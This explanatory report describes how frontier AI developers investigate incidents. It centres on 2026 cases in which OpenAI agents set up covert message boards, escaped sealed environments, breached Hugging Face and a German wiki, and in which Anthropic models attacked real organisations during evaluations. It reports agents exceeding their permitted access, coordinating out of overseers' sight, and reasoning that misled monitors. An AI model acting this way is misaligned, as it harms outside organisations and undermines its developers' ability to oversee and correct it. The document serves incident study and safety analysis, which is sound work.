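# Scope and mandate of incident investigations at frontier AI developers

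## Incident investigations and the agent incidents of 2026

An incident investigation is an inquiry into what went wrong and why. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on such inquiries for decades, but they are new at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its developer had set. The investigator establishes the order of events, looks for the causes and usually suggests how to prevent a repeat.

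The fullest example so far comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It was running AI agents internally, which are language models that pursue a task on their own by writing commands and using software tools. Between May and July 2026, these agents set up unapproved message boards, got onto the internet from environments that OpenAI had meant to seal, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from two outside organisations then investigated part of what happened.

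### What an investigation is for

Several other activities resemble an investigation and often run alongside one. The closest is incident response, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines as the coordinated work of containing an incident, limiting its effects and recovering from it. The Forum, which published this brief, is an association of six large developers, including OpenAI. Responders aim to stop the damage, which they can do without knowing its causes. Something similar may then happen again, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in early July. The Forum also distinguishes response from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority that a qualifying event has occurred.

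A safety evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under test conditions. It needs a working model, whereas an investigation can be done with records alone. In the OpenAI case, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, sent three researchers to OpenAI. They could not query the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based instead on about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and a copy of the agents' messages.

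An audit compares an organisation's practice with a standard, a law or a promise, and can begin without an incident. An auditor at OpenAI in August would have wanted to assess whether the company's safeguards and repair plan were adequate, which Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to do.

A law enforcement inquiry examines whether somebody broke the law and can lead to charges. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the case with the Morris worm, a program that also began as an experiment and escaped the lab. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, mentions an official investigation by Alabama. Prosecution and fact-finding conflict to some extent, since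 staff who expect charges will talk to a lawyer before they talk to an investigator. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that voluntary information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties or liability.

The question of motive shows most clearly what an investigation can add. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models so fixed on solving the benchmark that they went to Hugging Face to get the solutions. Hugging Face's engineers inferred much the same.

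Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' written reasoning, reached a different conclusion. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they got it, so they wanted to make it look honestly earned and went into Hugging Face mostly for clues about the scorer. Locking up the answer keys, the obvious fix on the earlier account, would therefore have left the agents' main motive in place. OpenAI still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver in its 26 August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

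### Mandate, scope and linked incidents

An investigator's mandate is the authority they work under: who appointed them, what they may demand and what they may publish. OpenAI, for example, invited the METR and Redwood team, let it request data but not retrieve it directly, and kept the right to redact what it published. An investigation's scope is the events, dates, systems and questions it covers. That team's investigation covered 26 June to 13 July 2026. The terms of reference are the document that sets the mandate and scope. For this investigation, that document was a 29 July agreement between the team and OpenAI, which listed seven questions.

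A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents planted a tampered software image in July where other OpenAI workloads could have loaded it, but the company found no evidence that any did. This near miss is also an incident by the definition above, because the agents had left the limits set for them. Anyone who drafts a reporting rule has to decide which category governs when an event fits both.

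Incidents are linked when one led to another, or when they share a cause, a system or a recurring pattern. The message boards of May and July 2026 are an example, because both ran on the same kind of internal server and the agents behind the July board had trained while the May board was in use.

### May and June: message boards and a German wiki

The server was a package server, which let agents install software without touching the internet directly. OpenAI ran it inside its research network, using a product named Artifactory. The table of timestamps at the end of OpenAI's technical report begins on 20 April 2026, when an agent first wrote a file to the server. The report's narrative begins on 8 May, with an agent whose task depended on online documents that it could not open. That agent tried to get out, failed, and left a file behind.

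On 12 May another agent, missing a file it needed for its task, left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. OpenAI counts this as the first message-board post. From the next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using what they had read on the board. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time.

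Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, agents in unrelated research wrote to the Hugging Face platform using login tokens that had leaked onto the public internet. OpenAI has no evidence that the two events are connected.

A separate group of agents was meanwhile writing to public websites. The main source is *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective and three co-authors published on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026. They found about 18,000 posts, most of them on a small, 25-year-old German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents were doing timed research tasks on the web, and OpenAI had meant them to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

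The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first posted successfully on the German one on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, when the agents began addressing one another directly. It stopped on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. IP addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the site on 21 June, and 33 of them visited on 26 June. Von Arx and her co-authors infer that OpenAI had found the posts and stepped in. They also think these agents were probably distinct from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, though they could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, not their internal reasoning.

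### 26 June to 7 July: administrator access, an alert and an outage

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator access to the package server. They kept that access for more than a week and used it to run their own commands.

The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

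Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity caused a server outage. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, found the administrator-level compromise and took the server offline. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, with the known route to administrator access blocked. The rebuild also wiped the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The incident response was quick. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware at that time of the message board or of the significance of the agents' communication. This suggests poor internal communication, since one team had seen message-board activity in late May and responders had identified the board again on 27 June. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came up.

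### 8 to 21 July: the attack, and how OpenAI found out

By the evening of 8 July agents had a new message board. Many of the agents that looked for help there had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever answered correctly. On 9 July agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them.

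The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Early that morning an agent extracted confidential data from one of the company's servers, and by about 16:00 UTC agents were running their own commands on its machines. From one such foothold, they gained administrator-level control across several server clusters in under 13 hours. They copied four private code repositories. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

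Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system whose origin the company did not yet know. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

Agents were by then also attacking OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. An alert that day set off the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to its own breach. The two companies then realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI's technical report treats the attack on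 its own infrastructure as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, although that attack led to the discovery.

### Scale, and the differing start dates

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs of early July. Roughly 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 went on to join the attack. These figures come from Wijk and colleagues, who report that around 95% of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly released. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 separate actions from its own evidence.

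The numbers are estimates because the outside team had to give much of the counting to AI agents. The agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. The numbers cover one message board over about five days and exclude the May and June boards and the wiki.

Sources agree that the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July but disagree about when it began, mostly because they count from different events.

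| Start date | Who uses it | What happened then |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Wijk and colleagues, for the incident as a whole | OpenAI launched the first of the ExploitGym runs |
| 8 July | OpenAI, in its technical report | Agents regained access to the internet |
| 9 July | Hugging Face's forensic timeline, as Schneier quotes it; also collusion.wiki | First agent action that Hugging Face could recover, at 02:28 UTC; the timeline includes preparations on outside systems |
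| 11 July | Wijk and colleagues, for the attack proper; OpenAI, for the compromise of Hugging Face | Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers |

Sources also disagree on when the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure began. The technical report gives 9 July and the company's summary gives 13 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 8 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. All three give 19 July as the end date.

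### One investigation, and the rest by other routes

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published theirs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the outside team's assignment as covering 7 to 13 July. The formal window opened on 26 June, but almost every transcript the team read dates from 7 July or later. The series of incidents lasted ten weeks, from the first attempted wiki edit on 11 May to the compromise on 19 July, and the independent investigation covered 18 days of that period and looked closely at seven.

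For the other weeks, the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account or on luck. The message boards of May and June became public in the Black Hat talk on 5 August. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but the METR and Redwood team's scope did not include confirming the talk's claims. The wiki posts became public on 4 September because independent researchers went looking for them. Neither of the August reports explicitly mentions the wiki. OpenAI then confirmed the episode. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it explained that it had historically treated misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) largely as a research question, and had handled Hugging Face as a security incident.

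On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Nine days later the company said that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but would not say when (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). In August OpenAI had written that the July events had no impact on customer data. Without a date for the leak, nobody outside the company can tell whether the two statements are consistent.

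By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents and was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data to establish its extent (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*, 2026). On 16 October it disclosed four more incidents and rated two of them critical. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

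Each disclosure made it harder to treat the attack on Hugging Face as a one-off. METR had proposed, in general terms, that any investigation of this kind consider whether the incident was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents. That question was not among the seven that the team and OpenAI agreed on.

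## Finding related incidents and deciding which belong together

An investigator can't tell whether an incident is part of a pattern without knowing what else happened, and victims often don't know that anything did. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It was able to contact two of them, and neither had noticed. An investigator therefore has to start with the developer's own records and then decide which events in them belong together.

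### How a look-back review works

A look-back review is a search of past logs for incidents that people missed when they happened. For AI agents, the logs are mostly transcripts, which record each command an agent ran and often its written reasoning. Reviewers choose a period and a set of records, decide what counts as a hit, and run a classifier (now often a language model) to flag suspicious transcripts, which people then check. The reviewers should also publish the number of runs they searched, because three incidents in a hundred runs would be far more alarming than three in a million.

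According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began such a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Staff halted all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

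All six were hacking exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden string, much as in ExploitGym. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

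Anthropic counted the four runs against one company as a single incident, so six runs became three incidents. A reader who sees only the total would not know about this grouping decision.

Incidents are harder for a classifier to pick out here than in most log searches. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, the contractor that supplied these exercises, points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of legitimate attacks. Most classifiers flag these along with the illegitimate ones. The incidents were also rare, occurring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, and they tended to come late, often hundreds of steps into a run.

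An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a classifier. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning repeatedly stated that the model's surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated that claim as true. A review should therefore also check facts that do not depend on the agent's account, such as which addresses it contacted.

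### The transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. These runs also had internet access. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic disclosed this fourth incident in September, bringing the total to seven runs.

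The July search had relied on AI agents, partly for speed, and the problem seems to have been which transcripts it covered. The denominator of 141,006 was exact but left out some relevant runs. This was an easy mistake to make because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the connection was open, so their records were a poor guide to which runs had internet access.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those, since there were too many for people to read. At one minute per transcript, a single full-time reader would need more than 70 years.

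The wider search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which doesn't rule out milder cases or near misses. Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, but not very strong evidence, because Anthropic knew about these four when it designed the search, and a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. A better check would be to plant staged incidents in the logs, without telling the people who run the search, and count how many they find.

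### Why a random sample would not be enough

Reading a random sample would take much less work than searching everything, and auditors in many fields do this. But sampling works badly for finding something very rare.

Take the six relevant runs among 141,006 and suppose that a reviewer reads a random fraction *f* of the total. Each relevant run has a chance *f* of being in the sample, so the chance that all six fall outside it is (1 − *f*)⁶. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the reviewer needs

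1 − (1 − *f*)⁶ ≥ 0.95, which gives *f* ≥ 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.393.

That is about 39% of all runs, or about 55,000. A sample of 1,000 runs would already be a lot to read, and it has about a 4% chance of containing even one.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every relevant run they read. If they recognise only half, the required sample doubles to roughly 111,000 runs. If they recognise fewer than 39%, even reading every transcript would not give a 95% chance.

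Finding every incident also requires a larger sample than finding a single run. Two of Anthropic's three July incidents consisted of one run each, so a reviewer would find them only if the sample included those runs. To have a 95% chance of finding all three incidents, the reviewer would need to read about 97% of the runs. Sampling is still useful for estimating how often common behaviour occurs, or for checking transcripts that a classifier has cleared, but it cannot replace a full search for rare events.

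### OpenAI's review, and what it counts

OpenAI is searching its 50 petabytes of records, working back month by month, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. After a broad search, three rounds of AI review narrow down the results, and human investigators look at what is left. The work uses about 7,000 specialised chips and costs over half a million dollars a day.

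The number of known cases has grown as OpenAI has continued its search. On 28 July it reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) records that it had notified dozens of third parties by late September. The figure of more than 100 organisations came a few days later. A month into the review, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but it expected to find more cases.

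These figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's because the two companies defined a hit differently. Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to real systems. OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed its security controls or affected the availability of its services. When unsure, it errs on the side of notifying, so a notice does not mean that anybody's system was compromised. OpenAI also counts what it calls "agent spam", where agents post on other people's websites. The German wiki would count as agent spam, but a search confined to break-ins would probably have missed it.

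The units also differ, since Anthropic's headline figures are for runs and incidents and OpenAI's is for organisations. OpenAI reports the volume it searched in petabytes rather than runs, so its count cannot be turned into a rate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes, a much larger number than any of these. Most of those episodes are presumably unsorted raw hits.

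OpenAI's cases also show why a review should cover more than tests that look dangerous. In June, its agents accessed four Australian government websites in unauthorised ways. One of their tasks was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The review found this in mid-August. A search limited to cybersecurity evaluations, where Anthropic started, would have missed it.

### Four tests for linking incidents

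Once a review has listed the incidents, somebody has to decide which to group together. There are four reasonable tests, and they can give different results for the same pair of events.

**Causal chain.** The investigator considers whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure is a clear example. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test run in which another internal model gained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Without those agents, the material would not have been there for the model to find.

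Two events can share a cause even if neither led to the other. Several of OpenAI's incidents began with tasks that agents could not complete by permitted means. The agent that tried to get out on 8 May had a task that OpenAI admits was effectively impossible, though OpenAI had not meant it to be. Many of the agents on the July message board were also stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

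One test for grouping incidents is whether they involved the same model or infrastructure. This is the easiest test to apply, since logs normally record both. A shared system explains little by itself, but it suggests where to look for a recurrence.

Incidents share a **recurring pattern** if agents did much the same thing in each, whether or not anyone knows why. This test is useful early on, when the causes are still unclear, and it is the easiest to pass.

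The table applies the tests to OpenAI's incidents, comparing each with the attack on Hugging Face. The entries about the wiki rely on evidence from collusion.wiki, and the others rely mainly on OpenAI's technical report.

| Event | Causal chain | Shared cause | Same system | Recurring pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May message board and internet access | Possible, through training | Yes: blocked tasks and a server that agents could write to | Yes: same kind of server | Yes |
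| 26 May use of leaked Hugging Face tokens | OpenAI has no evidence of one | Likely: credentials exposed online | Partly: same research environment, unrelated work | Yes: same platform, similar method |
| Posts on the German wiki, May to July | None known | Likely: training and oversight | Unknown | Yes |
| Takeover of the package server, 26 June to 5 July | Not directly: agents later found another way out | Yes: weak isolation and a missed warning | Yes: same server, evaluation and internal model | Yes |
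| Attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, July | No, on OpenAI's account | Yes: weak isolation | Partly: same research environment, at least one other model | Yes |

Every event in this series passes the pattern test, so that test cannot separate linked incidents from unlinked ones. No event definitely passes the causal test, and the strongest candidate is the May message board.

The July rebuild had wiped the old messages, so the agents that set up the next board could not have read them at the time. But those agents had trained while the May board was in use, and they may have learned then that leaving notes for other agents helps. The overlap in dates does not prove this. An investigator could check whether the model behind those agents had used the May board during training and whether it scored better when it did. They could also test whether a similar model with no such exposure sets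 up boards of its own.

### The German wiki

The wiki is the hardest case in the table. The people who found it believe that a separate group of agents was responsible, and looking up facts on public web pages is different work from breaking into software. No public evidence suggests that either group knew about the other.

OpenAI also kept the two matters apart. It filed the wiki posts under research because, as SiliconANGLE reported, it saw them as another instance of the misalignment it had already documented in its coding agents. That reason explains which department dealt with the posts, but it leaves open whether the two matters had a common cause.

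OpenAI's later *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, but has since concluded that the models were resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It presents posting on third-party sites as another result of the same underlying risk. On this account, the wiki and Hugging Face incidents pass the shared-cause test, at least in a broad sense.

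Oversight is a second, more specific possible shared cause. The cluster of OpenAI-linked visits to the wiki on 26 June came a day before responders noticed the message board on the package server. If the visitors were OpenAI staff looking into the posts, people at the company had seen two groups of agents within two days coordinating in places where the agents were not supposed to write. If the responders had known about the wiki, they might have taken the second board more seriously.

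There is some disagreement about whether OpenAI noticed the activity. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, writes that it went unnoticed until late August and that nothing in OpenAI's monitoring flagged it. That is hard to believe given the visits recorded by collusion.wiki and the abrupt stop in posting a day after those visits began. Oversight failed either way, but OpenAI needed better monitoring if it missed the activity, and better internal reporting if staff saw the posts and did not pass the news on. Internal reporting was also inadequate in the package server incident.

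Training is the weakest part of the case for a link, because little is public. The discoverers do not know which model was posting, or whether the task was part of training or a test. If the task was part of training, a later model could have carried the habit forward, as may have happened with the May message board. OpenAI could settle this by naming the model and the type of run.

### One contractor, several developers

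Some incidents at different developers are linked, and no developer can find these links by searching only its own logs. Irregular builds simulated networks for testing how well AI models can hack, and several leading developers use them. Anthropic named Irregular as the partner in the three July incidents, and the fourth also occurred in one of Irregular's exercises.

Other customers besides Anthropic were affected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* cites the site's earlier report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has acknowledged an incident involving Irregular and regards it as separate from the Hugging Face incident. The third developer appears to be Meta, which has also disclosed that models accessed real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls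 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Irregular counts these disclosures as one issue and concludes that the later ones, by other customers, are "not materially separate incidents". According to Irregular, engineers chose a company name for a fictional target, failed to notice that it matched a real domain, and left internet access on. Models from several customers then attacked the real domain in a handful of runs.

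Treating the events as a single issue is reasonable by the shared-cause test, at least for the attacks on that one domain, but it does not cover everything that happened in Irregular's exercises. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic reports that each of its three July incidents involved a different one. The malicious software package, for example, had nothing to do with the domain name. The incidents had the open internet connection in common. The same events can therefore be counted as one issue, as several incidents or as seven runs at Anthropic alone, and a contractor has an obvious interest in the smallest number.

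Attributing the incidents only to the contractor would also hide differences between the models. In July Anthropic took roughly that view, describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

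In a simulated recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The models needed the open connection to do damage, as Anthropic itself believes, but some were much more likely than others to do damage once online. The percentages may not carry over from the simulation to real networks.

This kind of experiment is probably the best available way to test a claim of shared cause. If the developer still has the model and allows access to it, an AI investigator can come close to rerunning an incident many times with one condition changed, which an aviation investigator cannot do. The METR and Redwood team could not do this for Hugging Face because it lacked access to the main model.

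### The pattern test in an escalation framework

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) have tried to turn the pattern test into a procedure. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order, then escalates the incident, issues an alert about it or discards it.

Their fourth criterion, which covers patterns, asks the assessor to check whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones inside a set time window. The cause can be technical, contextual or a matter of capability, and the window varies with the type. If the incidents share a cause, the assessor treats them as a single "composite cluster" and rates the severity of the whole. The idea comes partly from EU financial regulation, which requires firms to combine IT incidents that have the same root cause.

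Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten cases. In one, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. They estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, and the whole cluster 4 or 5, where 5 is catastrophic. Grouping the images made the case visible, but the higher rating is less certain than it looks. They also report that when they applied the scale's quantified descriptions, the case did not reach level 4 in any one category of harm, and the scale had no way to add up different kinds of harm.

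OpenAI's early incidents fit this criterion fairly well. The writable package server was a technical cause, the models' skill at finding unknown software flaws was a capability-related one, and the use of unsolvable tasks was a contextual one. By 27 June, an assessor with all the facts could have grouped together the May board, the unapproved internet access, the wiki and the compromised server. None had done damage on the scale of the later attack, but together they were a strong warning.

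No such assessor existed, and the criterion would not have helped without one. Applying it means comparing a new incident with earlier ones, which somebody must have recorded. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that escalation rules depend on definitions, which in turn depend on data. OpenAI had the data, because an internal team had seen message-board activity in late May, but it had no rule that made such activity an incident. A company that classifies misalignment as a research matter will have few earlier incidents to compare with a new one.

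The framework has had little testing so far. The ten test cases did not include OpenAI's, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different judgments. It also serves a different purpose from an investigation. A regulator who wants to know how serious a cluster is can include incidents when in doubt, but an investigator has to find out what happened in each one.

### Where to stop

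A shared cause isn't enough reason to investigate two incidents together, because if it were, every investigation would cover the whole company. Almost any two incidents at one company share some cause, since the same executives set the deadlines, the same teams trained the models, and the same budget paid for security.

"Misalignment" is too broad an explanation for deciding which incidents belong together. OpenAI's models may well resort to forbidden strategies when a task is hard, but that would link Hugging Face to the wiki, to the Australian websites and probably to most of the other organisations on OpenAI's list. An investigator who grouped incidents on that basis would have no reason to leave any out.

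A more useful test for grouping incidents is whether one specific fix would have prevented both or made both much less likely. Checking from inside each exercise that the internet was unreachable would have prevented all seven of Anthropic's runs, so they belong together. Replacing the package server would not have affected the wiki incident. But a rule requiring staff to report any unapproved communication between agents to the security team might have changed the response to both incidents, which is the best reason to link them.

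One objection is that nobody knows the right fix until they know the cause, which the investigation is supposed to find. Early explanations are also unreliable. OpenAI first described the Hugging Face incident as a security problem, and Anthropic first described its incidents as an operational problem, but within about two months both companies had moved towards explaining them as misalignment. In both cases the new explanation connected the incidents to a wider set of model behaviour, and companies will not always be eager to make that kind of revision.

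Investigators can partly get around this by grouping incidents twice. At the start, they can use facts unlikely to change, such as the model, server, contractor and dates. Once they understand the causes better, they can regroup the incidents and record what they moved and why. Another safeguard is a fixed time window, as in the framework by Gomez and colleagues. It will sometimes exclude a relevant event, but a company cannot adjust it afterwards to leave out an awkward one.

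Which incidents belong together may also depend on the question the investigator is trying to answer. An investigator explaining how agents got into Hugging Face needs the events at the package server and can leave out the wiki posts. The wiki posts are also needed if the question is why nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents sooner, because staff had probably seen the posts before the attack began.

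## Setting the dates, questions and access of an investigation

Once investigators know which incidents may be related, someone has to write terms of reference that set out which ones they will cover, what they will try to find out and what they may see. For the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed these terms with METR and Redwood on 29 July 2026, eight days after admitting responsibility. The three investigators started work at OpenAI's offices that evening.

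The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they kept finding gaps in the data while drafting and OpenAI invited them back to fill them. Since the terms loosened along the way, we can see what the investigation would have missed under some of the original limits.

### What METR wanted

METR had published its proposals for such investigations a day before the agreement, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them. METR wanted developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. Investigators would first establish what the agents did and which safeguards were active. They would then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and consider whether the developer's planned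 fixes would remove those causes.

That takes a lot of access. The table sets METR's list against what its own team got at OpenAI.

| What METR proposed | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, supplied by OpenAI |
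| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| For the most thorough investigations, removing parts of the training data to see what changes | Nothing, for the same reason |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan drew up a similar list a year earlier, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They distinguish three kinds of cause: system-related, such as training data; contextual, such as a malicious instruction planted where an agent will read it; and cognitive, such as the agent misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They recommend that developers keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

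By that standard, the METR and Redwood team had very good logs but little information about the system. It could say a lot about what the agents were thinking and the situation they were in, but very little about why training had produced models that reacted this way.

### Dates

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told Wijk and colleagues that it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. They could check the reason for the end date, since their transcripts show agents losing access to Hugging Face at about that time, but checking the reason for the start date was out of scope.

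Both dates are security milestones, but most of the agreed questions were about behaviour, and the agents had started leaving one another messages in May. Several OpenAI researchers told the team that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The team could report this but not investigate it, even though it might help explain why agents adopted the July board so readily.

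The end date made it harder to check whether agents had altered the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. According to its Black Hat talk, by 19 July agents had administrator rights over the cluster that ran the package server, so they could probably have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI copied them. The obvious way to check is to read the transcripts from that week, but the team did not have them because they fell outside the agreed dates.

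Wijk and colleagues think tampering was unlikely because they saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and saw little reason for agents to want to tamper. That reasoning is fair, but the failed attempts come from a period when agents mostly lacked administrator rights, so they are weak evidence about the following week. Agents that controlled more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July may also have found new ways to alter the transcripts.

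The period an investigation covers should run until somebody has secured the records, at least for the purpose of checking them. The harm to Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but the evidence was exposed for another week, which this rule would have added to the period.

The start date also makes the investigation look broader than it was, because the team closely examined only the last seven days. The report gives 26 June as the start of the agreed period, but Redwood's summary of the report gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Publishing the agreement word for word would have prevented this confusion.

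### Questions

The agreement contained seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and were they in use inside the company, used only for testing, or never meant for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
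6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble ones that METR had proposed. OpenAI requested the seventh, which turned out to be worth asking. ExploitGym's developers estimate that agents cannot break into roughly 30–40% of its targets through the specified flaw, and an agent given an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat.

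But the seventh question is about a benchmark that other people built. There was no matching question about OpenAI's decision to run it with tens of thousands of agents and the filters that normally block hacking switched off. Switching them off is standard for this kind of test, but an investigator might still want to examine that decision.

The agreement left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded anything else it did not list, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's own investigation and repair plan.

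These exclusions made the remaining questions harder to answer. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why so many of them took instructions from strangers on a message board, which bears directly on questions 4 and 6. The team reported the remark but did not investigate it further because training was out of scope.

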